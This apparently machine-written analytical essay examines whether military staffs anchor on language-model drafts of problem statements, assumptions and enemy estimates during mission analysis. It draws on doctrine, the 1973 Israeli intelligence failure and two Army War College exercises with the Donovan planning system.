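# Anchoring on AI-drafted problem statements, assumptions and enemy estimates in military mission analysis

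## What mission analysis produces and how a first draft can fix it

Mission analysis is the step of military planning in which a staff studies its orders and its situation and states the problem, before anyone proposes a plan. Some staffs now use language models to draft the problem statement, sort what the staff knows from what it must assume, and estimate what the enemy will do. These drafts save time, but officers see them before forming their own view, and people who start from an initial answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Few people have tested directly whether staffs anchor on AI drafts, so the concern is based largely on how mission analysis works and how much of the later plan depends on it.

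### The step and its products

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receipt of the mission; mission analysis; the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action (candidate plans); and production of the order. Headquarters that combine several services use the joint planning process, which also has seven steps, with mission analysis second. The Army's manual is FM 5-0. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, cites its November 2024 edition. The joint manual is JP 5-0, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff updated in December 2020 (Simons Center, *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*). *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), which tests how well language models do mission analysis, still graded them against that edition.

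Suppose, as a simplified example, that a division has to attack an enemy beyond a river and orders one of its brigades to get the division across by dawn on the third day. The brigade's staff has maps, the division's order, an intelligence summary and an engineer report on a highway bridge in the middle of the brigade's sector.

The staff starts by identifying the brigade's tasks. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a guide to the Marines' version of this step, separates specified tasks, which appear in the orders, from implied tasks, which a unit must do to accomplish a specified one. Tasks of either kind are essential if the mission can't succeed without them. Getting the division across by dawn is a specified task. Clearing the far bank of troops who could fire on the crossing is an implied task, as is directing the traffic. The staff then identifies the limits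 on the brigade, which are constraints (things it must do) and restraints (things it must not do, such as shelling the town beside the bridge).

Intelligence officers meanwhile prepare the enemy estimate. The U.S. Army's manual for this is *ATP 2-01.3* (2019, since amended), and the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCRP 2-10B.1* describes the same work in four steps. The officers define the operational environment, describe its effects on operations, evaluate the enemy, and determine the enemy's courses of action. They usually brief two of these, the most likely and the most dangerous. At the river, the most likely might be a defense at the bridge, and the most dangerous a counterattack when half the division has crossed.

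The staff uses all this to write a problem statement (what stands between the present situation and the desired one), restate its mission in a single sentence of task and purpose, and propose criteria for comparing the plans it will develop later. Barton (2025), in *MDMP & Risk*, explains that staffs draft the criteria during mission analysis "to avoid bias", since an officer who already prefers one plan could choose criteria that favor it.

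Every later step builds on these products, so a judgment missed at this stage carries through the plan, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out. Staffs still tend to hurry. *Planning*, an April 2025 U.S. Army article on common staff failings, describes staffs that jump straight to courses of action, although FM 5-0 proposes spending about 30 percent of planning time on mission analysis. The work is also slow. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team would need a week or more to write a brief on one of their scenarios. Harrell counts nine authorized people in a division's plans cell and estimates that each pass through the process takes about two days during combat. A model that returns a full draft in minutes therefore meets a real need.

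### Facts and assumptions

In planning, a fact is information the staff treats as verified, and an assumption is something it has not verified but accepts so that planning can continue. Army doctrine, as Barton sums it up, requires an assumption to be likely to be true and necessary for planning. The staff must then try to turn it into a fact by asking for information or sending someone to look. The Marine Corps Association says an assumption must be logical, realistic and essential for planning, and must not rule out something the adversary is able to do.

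Barton would go further and list only assumptions that pose a challenge or an opportunity, meaning those whose failure would make the plan much harder to carry out or make a better one possible. In *3-21 Assumptions*, a Marine Corps University lesson on this step, planners then record and track their assumptions and, where possible, send them to the higher headquarters so that the commander there knows what risk the subordinate is accepting. Once fighting starts, Harrell has the future operations cell, which plans the next fight, confirm or disprove the assumptions.

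All this machinery attaches to assumptions. Nobody sends a patrol to confirm something already on the list of facts.

The engineer report that rates the bridge as strong enough for tanks dates from the previous autumn, before a spring flood and months of military traffic. A plan that uses the bridge can reasonably assume that it still carries tanks, because this is probably true and the plan depends on it. Listing it as an assumption obliges the staff to send engineers to check, but if it is listed as a fact, nobody has to. Hardening is this change from an uncertain or aging report to a stated fact, and a model condensing a long packet of documents can cause it by dropping one date. The error can also pass down the chain of command. Under joint doctrine, subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they have proof to the contrary, though they should challenge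 any that look unrealistic. A brigade that inherits a hardened fact from its division has even less reason to check it.

### The problem statement and the criteria

Officers often regard the problem statement as a formality. Barton recalls a battalion executive officer who put one on the screen and asked the commander, in a bored voice, to say when he had finished reading so the briefing could continue. The commander was furious. Barton, then a junior officer, saw this happen twice and could not understand why anyone cared.

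In *The Problem Statement*, Spurlin (2017), who taught tactics at the Army's Command and General Staff College, argues that the wording of the problem shapes the type and quality of the solutions a staff finds. Spurlin advises the staff to ask how the present state differs from the desired one and what prevents the change, and to keep what the unit must do out of the statement, because including part of the solution biases the search. Fonseca (2023), in *Using the Army Design Methodology Process to Frame Problems*, likewise counts presumed solutions, along with vagueness and narrowness, among the faults that stop a staff from framing a problem. Both draw on Army design methodology, the Army's method for framing unfamiliar problems before detailed planning. They write as practitioners, and neither tested the advice on staffs.

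The advice is harder to follow than it sounds. Spurlin's example of a tactical problem statement begins with how an armored brigade "seize[s] crossing sites along the Cottonwood River" in support of an artillery brigade. Seizing sites is already an answer to the question of how to support the artillery. A higher headquarters may have ordered the seizure, in which case the staff cannot ask a wider question. But readers of this statement, or of one drafted by a model, cannot tell from the wording alone whether the verb came from the order or from the drafter's first idea.

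The wording of the problem statement matters so much because the other products are connected to it. Barton regards the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the comparison criteria as nearly the same list of risks in three formats, and wants the same people to write all three together. Spurlin would derive one or more criteria from each obstacle in the problem statement, and notes that the decision-making process does not refer to the statement again after the mission analysis briefing. From then on the staff judges plans by the criteria. This is efficient and keeps the plan tied to the problem, but it also means that a narrowly worded statement still influences how the staff judges plans after they have stopped looking at it. Early criteria protect a staff from favoring one plan over another, but not from a frame that every plan shares. A frame is the account of the situation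 that determines what counts as the problem, what is relevant and what counts as a solution.

### One river, two drafts

Imagine that the brigade's staff could receive either of two drafts, both from the same documents.

| Product | The bridge draft | The crossing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | How does the brigade seize the highway bridge by dawn on day three? | How does the brigade get the division across the river by dawn on day three? |
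| Load of the bridge | Fact: it carries tanks | Assumption: it still carries tanks; the last inspection was in autumn |
| Enemy estimate | The enemy will defend at the bridge | The enemy will probably defend at the bridge, and could also demolish it |
| Restated mission | Seize the bridge so that the division can attack | Open crossings so that the division can attack |
| Criteria | Speed of the seizure; losses at the bridge | Hour at which the last battalion is over; crossings left if one fails |

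Officers who start from the bridge draft might write three courses of action: an attack straight down the highway, an attack from the north, and a helicopter landing on the far bank with an attack to join it. All three end at the same bridge, though they look like different plans on a map. Army doctrine requires courses of action to differ significantly from one another, but officers apply that test only to the plans they have already written, so it doesn't lead them to consider a floating bridge at a bend upstream, rafts for the tanks, or a crossing through the neighboring brigade's sector.

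The entries in the bridge draft also support one another. If the bridge is certain to carry tanks, it is worth fighting for. If the enemy will defend there, the fight looks unavoidable. If the problem is how to seize the bridge, the rest of the river seems irrelevant. An officer who checks any one entry against the other two will find it consistent with them.

Under the crossing draft, the same enemy estimate becomes a reason to cross somewhere else, because an enemy who masses at the bridge has fewer troops to watch the bend upstream. In Barton's terms, the likely defense has turned from a challenge into an opportunity. Fonseca gives a similar, smaller example of a staff that must protect a supply route. Whether the staff questions the assumption that the enemy will attack the route determines how large a force it thinks it needs.

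On the second day, a drone photographs a cracked pier, and the engineers doubt that the bridge will hold anything heavier than a truck. A staff that has planned around crossings moves to another site, but one that has planned around the bridge may well add a repair party, send the light vehicles first and keep the rest of its plan. By then it might also have a practical reason to do so, because nobody requested the floating bridge and it is a day's drive to the rear. To replace the frame, the staff would have to ask whether the brigade still needs that bridge at all. Barton warns of a similar problem when he advises commanders not to tie the key tasks in their intent to particular objectives or routes, because subordinates need to know what to do if a bridge is gone. His example is the airborne landings on D-Day. Very few units came down in their planned drop zones, yet they blocked the approaches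 to Utah Beach and took the causeway exits, because those tasks did not depend on where anyone landed.

The process gives a staff some chances to catch the mistake. Barton wants the staff to review its critical assumptions after every turn of the wargame, where it tests its plan against the enemy's. Harrell likens a division's daily update briefing to a daily mission analysis. He also values the handover from one planning cell to another, because newcomers ask questions that the original planners no longer think of after days with the same problem. These are real safeguards, but they are weaker here than they look. Barton's review covers only assumptions, so it would miss the bridge's load, which is listed as a fact. The review also depends on a wargame, and Harrell reports that observers of the Army's large command-post exercises typically see plans go from course-of-action development to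 targeting without one.

### Anchoring, automation bias and fair agreement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring in their 1974 *Science* article, "Judgment under Uncertainty". They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among participants who saw the number 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although the number was plainly irrelevant. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In another experiment in the article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for those shown 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for those shown the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer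 is 40,320. These students anchored on the result of their own first few multiplications rather than on a number someone had given them.

The 1974 results do not cover two features of planning. First, a decent draft contains a good deal of information about the river, whereas a wheel of fortune contains none about the United Nations, so some movement toward the draft is simply learning. Second, people can adjust a percentage too little because it lies on a scale, but there is no such scale between "seize the bridge" and "cross upstream", so a staff either considers the other crossing or does not. For mission analysis, then, anchoring means staying too close to the first account received even after reasons to move away have appeared, and whether staffs do this needs separate evidence.

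Automation bias, unlike anchoring, means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. An officer shows automation bias by copying the bridge's load from the AI draft without opening the engineer report, because the system is usually right. An officer who opens the report, notices the date, corrects the entry and goes on planning around the bridge has checked the output but may still have anchored on the draft. Anchoring can also come from a predecessor's draft or a colonel's first remark. The two biases can occur together, but they need different remedies. Making officers verify each line against its source addresses automation bias but doesn't change how the draft frames the problem. To counter early fixation, Spurlin suggests that members of a planning group write down their own ideas in silence before sharing any. A staff that has already read the draft can no longer do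 this with a fresh mind.

Some agreement with a draft is also correct. If marsh lines both banks for thirty kilometers on either side of the highway, "how does the brigade seize the bridge?" is a good question, and a staff that looks at the other sites, sends engineers to the span and returns to the draft's wording has done its job. Its final brief might match, word for word, the brief of a staff that never looked, so resemblance between a draft and the final brief isn't enough to show that the staff anchored on the draft.

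To demonstrate anchoring, an experimenter would have to give comparable staffs different drafts of the same material and show that each staff adopts a frame close to its own draft, then keeps that frame when evidence against it arrives.

Both parts are necessary. Staffs with different drafts might start with different frames because they are short of time and reasonably trust the draft they have. A staff that keeps its frame after seeing the photograph of the cracked pier could be stubborn about an idea of its own, and only comparison with a staff that had the other draft can show where the idea came from. The new evidence must also be strong enough that a staff with no draft would change course on seeing it. An exercise with one staff and one draft can show that officers had the opportunity to anchor, and perhaps that they rewrote very little, but it can't show what they would have written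 without the draft.

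## Problem framing in military design doctrine

A staff can keep a problem frame despite strong evidence against it, even without AI. Israeli military intelligence did so in autumn 1973, when its analysts watched two armies mass on Israel's front lines and judged that neither was about to attack.

### The Israeli "concept" of 1973

The analysts reasoned from two assumptions, which Israelis call the *konzepzia*, or concept. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force at its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not yet have the aircraft, so the analysts concluded that neither country would attack. They could then explain almost any warning, including what the two armies were doing at the front, as something other than preparation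 for war.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, described how this worked in the days before the attack. The forces opposite Israel were larger than ever before, and many warning reports reached the research branch of military intelligence. Its analysts read the Syrian deployment as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like those of earlier years. Given these harmless explanations, the director of military intelligence also held back from measures that might have produced more information. On Friday, October 5, the analysts began to lose confidence, but they still rated war "low probability" in their summary. At about 4:30 the next morning the director reported that the attack would come at 18:00, but it came at about 14:00.

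Israel's planners also made an assumption about their own side. The director had promised the armed forces that he could always warn them in time to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, yet it hardened into a fact on which planners built the country's defense. Nobody worked out a detailed plan for the regular forces alone to stop a surprise attack on both fronts.

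The commission's findings about individual officers bear more directly on anchoring. The director, Major General Eliyahu Zeira, had held the post for only a year. He inherited a way of thinking that the research branch had already settled on, and then strengthened it. Brigadier General Arye Shalev, who ran the research, testified that he had treated the concept flexibly and was ready to reassess it, but his department's documents showed that his assessments had always stayed within its framework. An officer who reports having used a draft only as a starting point may likewise be sincere but wrong. No other body in Israel evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet received only one estimate. The commission recommended ending the chief of staff's appointment, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* names four intelligence officers whom the commission also wanted dismissed.

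Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, argues that the commission blamed the wrong belief. In his account, the condition about air power was excellent intelligence from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser. Egypt wanted a weapon that could reach Israeli cities and so deter Israeli air raids. Analysts expected it to wait for Soviet strike aircraft, but Scud missiles could do the same job and had been in Egypt since early summer. The analysts debated the Scuds and wrongly judged that Egypt probably could not use them yet. They also underestimated the chance that President Sadat would fight before his arsenal was complete. Oren blames the ministers and generals more, because they set the "low probability" estimate aside more than a day before the war but still did not call up the reserves, trusting the regular army to hold.

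Oren is a columnist arguing a case, but he has a point that the commission's scope left out diplomacy. His version of the concept is also the more troubling one for planners. In his version, analysts who asked whether their source was reliable would have correctly answered yes, but they also needed to ask whether the condition had since been met.

### From wicked problems to Army doctrine

Military design grew out of a different literature, on why some problems resist planning. The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, an extract from a commercial guide to doctrine, describes the Army's method as a mix of military theory, critical and creative thinking, and "writings on the nature of problems". The best known of these writings, "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", also dates from 1973. In it, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught at Berkeley, called many public policy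 problems "wicked", meaning among other things that they have no definitive formulation. Street crime, one of their examples, can be explained by too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation implies a different remedy. The facts about crime do not settle which explanation to use, so whoever writes the problem statement also chooses what kind of solution to look for.

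Donald Schön applied the idea to professional work in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). Engineers know how to build a road once someone has decided which road to build. If the road then destroys a neighborhood, they face a confused situation that engineering cannot resolve. Schön called the work of deciding what to build "problem setting". In it, people name what they will attend to and frame the context in which they will attend to it. A good practitioner treats the frame as an experiment, acts on it, and changes it if the results don't fit.

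The Israeli military built a planning method called systemic operational design on ideas of this kind. The Australian Department of Defence's *Design Thinking* dates the method to 1995. The School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains the U.S. Army's campaign planners, traces its own involvement to Exercise Unified Quest in 2005, and in July 2007 it was assigned to develop design for the Army. An intermediate version appeared in January 2008 as *The U.S. Army Commander's Appreciation and Campaign Design*, a pamphlet from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). The Americans did not adopt the whole Israeli method because, according to the U.S. Army's May 2010 article *Unleashing Design*, it had proved too complicated for most commanders and left too much to their staffs.

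The U.S. Army added design to its main planning manual, *The Operations Process*, in March 2010. The manual uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to explain why design was needed. Three division commanders first received orders to defeat the Iraqi army and seize key cities, a familiar task that they planned in the usual way. Soon afterwards, they received new instructions to "establish a safe and secure environment" in Baghdad and two provinces. Before they could plan this, they had to work out what was making these places unsafe. A ClearanceJobs writer who helped present the new doctrine recalls a superior saying that the Army was very good at solving problems but less good at identifying the right one first.

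The Army withdrew the 2010 manual in 2012 and gave design its own manual, ATP 5-0.1, in 2015. In 2022 a new FM 5-0 absorbed material from ATP 5-0.1, as Stenson (2022) reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Fonseca lists the tools in ATP 5-0.1 for framing a problem, including brainstorming, questioning assumptions, and "four ways of seeing", in which a staff asks how each side sees itself and the other. Applied to Egypt in 1973, this last tool might have shown that Sadat, by Oren's account, needed some early gains and then diplomacy rather than a victory.

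### How a staff frames a problem

The outline of design doctrine has changed little since 2010. A staff frames the operational environment, frames the problem, develops an operational approach and hands the result over for detailed planning. It may go back and forth among these activities, and it reframes when the result no longer fits. Suppose a division receives the order of 2003 for a single province.

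Framing the environment begins with guidance from above. The staff then describes the people and groups who matter in the province, how their relations developed and where those relations are heading. For each group, it asks about tendencies (what the group will probably do if nobody interferes) and potentials (what it could become). A tribal militia might tend to guard its own villages and have the potential to join the police. The staff also lists the conditions that make up the desired end state. It records all this in a narrative and usually a diagram, though the U.S. Army warns that diagrams of many relationships can become too complicated to give much insight.

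To frame the problem, the staff compares the present with the end state and looks for tensions, meaning friction among the groups that could help or block the change. The militia may be fighting because the new police come from a rival tribe, because smuggling pays for it, or because it expects the foreign troops to leave. All three could be true. Under the 2010 doctrine, the commander identifies the problem by deciding how to address the tensions. Another commander could use the same facts to defend a different problem statement.

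The operational approach is a broad account of the actions that should produce the desired conditions. If the commander has settled on the rival tribes, the approach might be to recruit police from both before moving against the smugglers. *An Integrated Planning System* (Greer, Banach and colleagues, 2018), a handbook from the Army's behavioral research institute, calls for an approach broad enough to allow several courses of action. An approach that names a particular bridge, as in the river-crossing example, is too narrow.

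The staff then takes the problem statement, the commander's initial intent and planning guidance, and a narrative of the mission into mission analysis. Greer and colleagues add to this list the explicit assumptions behind the frame and measures for telling whether they still hold. These products do not always exist, because staffs usually use design for a campaign or a long deployment and may skip it when they have a single task and two days. Experienced staffs that skip it use the same tools within mission analysis. If a staff that skipped design has a model draft the mission analysis, the model's frame may be the only one anybody writes.

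### When to reframe

Reframing means revising or discarding the hypotheses that underlie the design, which can lead to a new problem statement and an entirely new planning effort. A 2010 U.S. Army manual lists three usual triggers: a major event that catastrophically changes the environment, a scheduled review that reveals a problem, and an assessment that casts doubt on the staff's understanding or on the relevance of its approach. A commander may conclude that the desired conditions have changed, are out of reach, or can't be achieved with the current approach. The manual also calls for reframing after success, because success changes the situation too and organizations that have just succeeded tend not to reflect.

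A frame can hide a major event from the people who hold it. Egypt's deployment in 1973 was unprecedented, but analysts who had classified it as an exercise did not see it as a major event. Reviewing a frame on a fixed date helps because nobody needs to be alarmed first. The review works better if the staff recorded, when it adopted the frame, what observation would invalidate it. For the Israeli concept, one such observation could have been the arrival in Egypt of missiles able to hit Israeli cities. But analysts disagreed about whether Egypt's Scuds were usable, so the staff would also have had to decide in advance how to act while the evidence was in dispute.

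Likewise, if a drafted frame comes without its assumptions or anything that would count against it, officers have no agreed reason to give it up.

### How much of this staffs do

Critics have said from the start that the doctrine is unclear, and some of its wording supports them. General Martin Dempsey's foreword to the 2010 manual describes design as "neither a process nor a checklist", and the current doctrine prescribes no fixed steps. This suits unfamiliar problems but makes it hard to tell whether a staff has done design. The student text from the School of Advanced Military Studies already noted that terminology in the field was diverging. *Reintroducing Conceptual and Detailed Planning* (Cooney, 2012) described resistance among senior officers and confusion over which work belongs to design and which to the military decision-making process. Greer and colleagues, who gathered their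 material in 2012 and 2013, reported that units were combining the two without adequate doctrine or training.

Clearer manuals might fix that but would not make staffs use the method. In *Integrating Design into the Soldier Culture*, Steddum writes that the Army has never spread design thinking much beyond the officers who study it for operational planning and a few knowledge managers above brigade level. Soldiers and junior officers instead learn the decision-making process step by step. Steddum, who teaches at the Army's Warrant Officer Career College, bases this on professional judgment rather than a survey. The claim is consistent with Barton's account of officers who treated the problem statement as a formality.

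If Steddum is right, a model's draft often replaces a paragraph written in a hurry by one tired major, rather than the long discussion that doctrine describes. Staffs then lose less by letting the model frame the problem, but many of the officers reviewing the draft have had little practice in noticing that it frames the problem in a particular way.

### Handing the frame to a model

The argument against delegating the framing to a model is that officers learn things from the discussion that the final page doesn't contain. Greer and colleagues want the commander to lead the framing in person and to make the staff argue. They use "discourse" to mean candid exchange without fear of retribution, in which officers develop ideas together, look for their own biases and work through disagreements. Officers who have done this remember which other explanations they considered, who argued for them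 and what would have to happen for one of them to look right after all. Officers who receive the page from a model have no such memory, so when the militia keeps fighting after its men have joined the police, they have no rejected explanation to go back to.

The closest evidence comes from planning exercises at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who both teach there, draw on these exercises in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Student teams that followed the standard procedure often converged quickly on similar analyses and courses of action. When instructors pushed them to ask what kept the adversary's system going, or how its leaders understood risk, their understanding of the situation often changed. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions about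 what the operation had to achieve.

These observations support the claim that time spent on the problem changes the frame. They do not show that the new conclusions were better. Sookermany and Slensvik give no counts and do not compare teams with and without AI. The early convergence came from a template, which suggests that a staff can lose the discussion without any software. A model might make the loss harder to notice. Denzel warns in *AI is being misunderstood as a breakthrough in planning. It’s not* that clear strategic language produced quickly feels like better planning. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) proposes mandatory reflection phases in planning exercises to counter automation bias. These phases might also restore some of the discussion if officers use them to question the frame as well as the model's facts.

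As a defender of AI drafting could point out, orders from above already limit how freely staffs can frame a problem. Framing begins with the higher commander's guidance, and the U.S. Army's 2010 manual makes clear that design gives nobody license to disregard instructions. But the manual also warns that well-meant guidance without detailed study can lead to an untenable solution, and it expects a commander who finds the guidance unclear or the goal unachievable to raise this with the headquarters that issued it. Someone there can explain why the division wants a particular crossing, change the order and answer for the result. A model can generate a reason for its wording when asked, but it has no purpose of its own for the operation that the staff is obliged to serve.

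As in Spurlin's example, the wording of a model's draft does not by itself show which parts came from the order. The reply therefore works best for a narrow task under a detailed order, which leaves little of the frame open. It is weak for an order like the one from 2003, which named a condition and left the staff to identify the obstacles to it.

The other reply is that a model can write ten frames almost as easily as one. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, argue more broadly that systems of several cooperating AI agents could redefine operational art, the craft of linking strategic aims to tactical action. Generating rival frames this easily would help with one fault the Agranat Commission identified, which was that the cabinet received only a single evaluation. A useful rival frame gives the same observations a different meaning. If Israeli analysts had worked through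 the possibility that Egypt would fight for limited gains, the exercise on the canal would have looked like preparation.

Having a rival problem frame is not enough to prevent surprise. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* records that American analysts considered whether Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose militarily, yet they were still surprised. Ten frames from one model may also differ only in emphasis and share what the model took from the documents, such as an assumption about a bridge that is now stated as fact. Someone must still choose among the frames, and a commander who picks the most convincing of ten paragraphs has skipped the discussion just as much as one who accepts the only paragraph offered.

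Rival frames address the complaint that a staff sees too few possibilities, but they address the complaint about learning only if officers argue over them. A staff could prompt that argument by assigning each frame to an officer who must defend it and say what evidence would favor it over the others. This takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save, but less than framing the problem from scratch. It is an open question whether this would reduce a staff's anchoring on the first draft it read.

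### Concepts built into planning software

Rival frames might also resemble one another because the software has a theory of war built into it. Sookermany and Slensvik make this argument about the center of gravity, the source of strength on which an adversary depends. In what they call the Anglo-American tradition, planners break an adversary down into critical capabilities, the requirements for those capabilities, and the vulnerabilities in those requirements, then aim at the decisive points this reveals.

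Other traditions direct planners' attention elsewhere. German commanders thought of the *Schwerpunkt*, or main focus, as something a commander creates by using judgment to concentrate effort when an opportunity appears. Soviet planners sought to wear down the enemy's whole system through simultaneous and successive operations in depth. In Chinese writing on systems destruction, the aim is also to disrupt the whole system. A planner who applies center-of-gravity analysis to an adversary organized differently may identify a node that looks decisive on the chart but matters little to the adversary.

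Sookermany and Slensvik expect AI to amplify whichever tradition already shapes the planning process. A tool's designers choose its data, training material and interface, and those choices reflect a view of what is relevant. Pattern recognition and network mapping suit the search for critical nodes, but a commander's feel for a passing opportunity is hard to encode for a machine. Over time, planners may attend mostly to what the system represents well. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, similarly warns against relying too much on quantitative metrics and algorithmic outputs. Keeping a human in the loop would not help much, because a reviewer who shares the tool's concepts will find its output sensible.

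The argument is plausible, but Sookermany and Slensvik base it on teaching experience and reasoning about how such tools work, not on tests of a particular system. It also applies more to a program built to map networks, which can hardly do anything else, than to a general language model. A language model was trained on Soviet and Chinese theory as well as American manuals, and can write in any of these traditions if asked. Its bias more likely comes from the form it fills in. If the form has a box for the adversary's center of gravity, the model will enter one even if the adversary has none. A staff could check for this effect by running the same documents through the tool with and without the box and comparing the problem statements.

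## Two Army War College exercises in July 2025

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, has been trying out language models in its wargames and courses. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two of its exercises from July 2025. In a wargame on July 18, a team adopted a model's plan and took half an hour to notice that it lacked the resources to carry out the plan. In a crisis exercise on July 1, neither the students nor the model accounted for Taiwan when responding to a Chinese cyber-attack. Wilcox and Metcalf regard the wargame as a case of anchoring and the crisis exercise as proof that language models cannot produce new ideas by reasoning.

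Both groups used Donovan, a planning-support system made by Scale AI. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) classifies it as a program for mission analysis. In the wargame, Donovan ran on a classified network and used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released in May 2024.

### The Pacific wargame

The college already knew some of Donovan's faults because its wargamers had used the system for a week in late May 2025. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed movement times from its data instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography, and couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless users managed its memory. The program that paid for the licenses could not fund improvements, so Donovan did not get better.

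The July 18 game, which concerned US Army Pacific, was part of a course for officers on the staffs of theater armies, the Army headquarters that each cover a region of the world. Because of the earlier experience, the organizers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset but did not forbid it. When they allowed it early on, while the team was working on operational design (the broad framing that precedes detailed planning), the players immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

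Donovan's first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the players realized that this made the plan unworkable. One of them defended it anyway, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judged that the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to adjust the plan.

Wilcox and Metcalf don't specify which resource ran short or what the players typed. The players may never have entered the limits into Donovan, in which case the mistake was partly theirs. Or Donovan may have had the limits and still proposed more than they allowed, which would fit its trouble with calculation in May.

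### The assumption behind the plan

The plan depended on the unstated assumption that the force had everything the plan required. A staff that had written this down would have had to ask its logisticians whether it was true. In the river-crossing example, the bridge's load was at least on the list of facts, where an attentive officer could question it. An unlisted assumption comes to light only if someone asks what would have to be true for the plan to work, and a plan that reads as finished gives people little reason to ask. The players began working out how to carry out the plan before asking whether the force could do it. If Wilcox and Metcalf are right about the anchoring, the players anchored on the impression that the plan was feasible more than on any particular move in it.

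The player's reply is better evidence of automation bias than of anchoring, because the speaker relied on the machine's output instead of the check the others had just made. The reply is also ambiguous, since someone may have asked Donovan earlier whether the plan was feasible and been told yes. In that case the team did check the plan, but only with the system that had written it. Either way, one person made this remark after the team had already seen the problem, so it can't explain why the whole team took thirty minutes to see it.

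The case bears on problem framing only indirectly, because the team had asked for a solution. Any solution implies some version of the problem, so players who adopt a solution may also adopt its version of the problem without noticing. But Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how the team defined its problem before or after the plan failed. The failure may not have changed that definition, since a team that runs short of ships can drop an objective or postpone a landing without rethinking the problem.

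A poor problem statement might also be harder to catch than a poor plan. The wargame exposed the shortage within half an hour, because a plan that needs more than the force has will fail in play. A problem statement that is too narrow can still lead to plans that work, and players who win with such a plan never learn that they overlooked one that needed fewer resources.

It is also unclear whether Donovan slowed the team down. Staffs without AI also write plans they can't supply, and Wilcox and Metcalf report no team that played the same game without the model. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* makes a similar complaint about the whole field, saying that wargaming with AI produces "too little comparative evidence". It calls for every major US wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it. Scale AI sells Donovan and wants the military to adopt such tools faster, but a skeptic would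 want the same trials. They would show whether teams with Donovan notice a shortage later than teams without it.

### The China crisis exercise

The July 1 exercise was for Army strategists in their basic course. In the scenario, China had carried out a cyber-attack, and the students had to propose a US policy in response. The policy they eventually proposed was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation.

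At the end, the lead facilitator said that student proposals had been failing to address Taiwan or the wider region ever since Taiwan had faded from the news. Neither the scenario nor any of the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan had not brought it up.

The omission matters because China claims Taiwan and the United States might help defend it. A cyber-attack might be a limited act of coercion, or it might be the first step in an operation against the island, meant to slow the American response. A restrained policy could suit a limited act but leave US forces badly placed if an operation followed.

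The students and the model, Donovan, both left out Taiwan, but this is not evidence of anchoring, because both could easily have got the omission from a scenario that didn't mention it. The facilitator's remark suggests that students had been leaving Taiwan out for some time, for reasons related to the news. Donovan failed to correct the omission, which is a shortcoming in an adviser, but there is no sign that it caused it. It might have made the omission harder to notice by giving the students a page that looked complete. To find out, an instructor could give one class no draft and another a draft that mentions Taiwan, then see which class discusses Taiwan.

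The students' milder policy is evidence against simple anchoring, though it doesn't rule out a weaker effect. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (a diplomatic protest) to 10 (a military strike), Donovan recommended an 8 and the students settled on a 4. Students who had never seen the recommendation might have settled on a 2. The result still deserves more weight than the July 18 remark about the machine, because it concerns what a whole group produced. Wilcox and Metcalf mention it in passing and do not discuss how it fits with their account of anchoring.

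The students changed the strength of the response but not the definition of the crisis. A framing can persist through heavy editing in this way, though in this exercise it most likely came from whoever wrote the scenario.

Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both exercises "anecdotal and experiential". The observers also had reason to expect trouble with Donovan after the game in May, and people who expect a bias are more likely to interpret a slow half hour as evidence of it.

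### Whether a model can reason to a new explanation

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly from the omission of Taiwan that no amount of prompting will make a generative model do abduction, which commanders need. Abduction means inferring an explanation from incomplete or surprising evidence. Pfaff gives the example of armored vehicles that are unusually far apart. Vehicles are harder to detect when they are far apart, so perhaps the crews are trying to avoid detection. Induction generalizes from earlier cases, and Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative models can do only this, because they predict text from patterns in their training data. Citing the historian Lawrence Freedman's study of command since the Korean War, they argue that commanders need abduction because command decisions follow no stable pattern.

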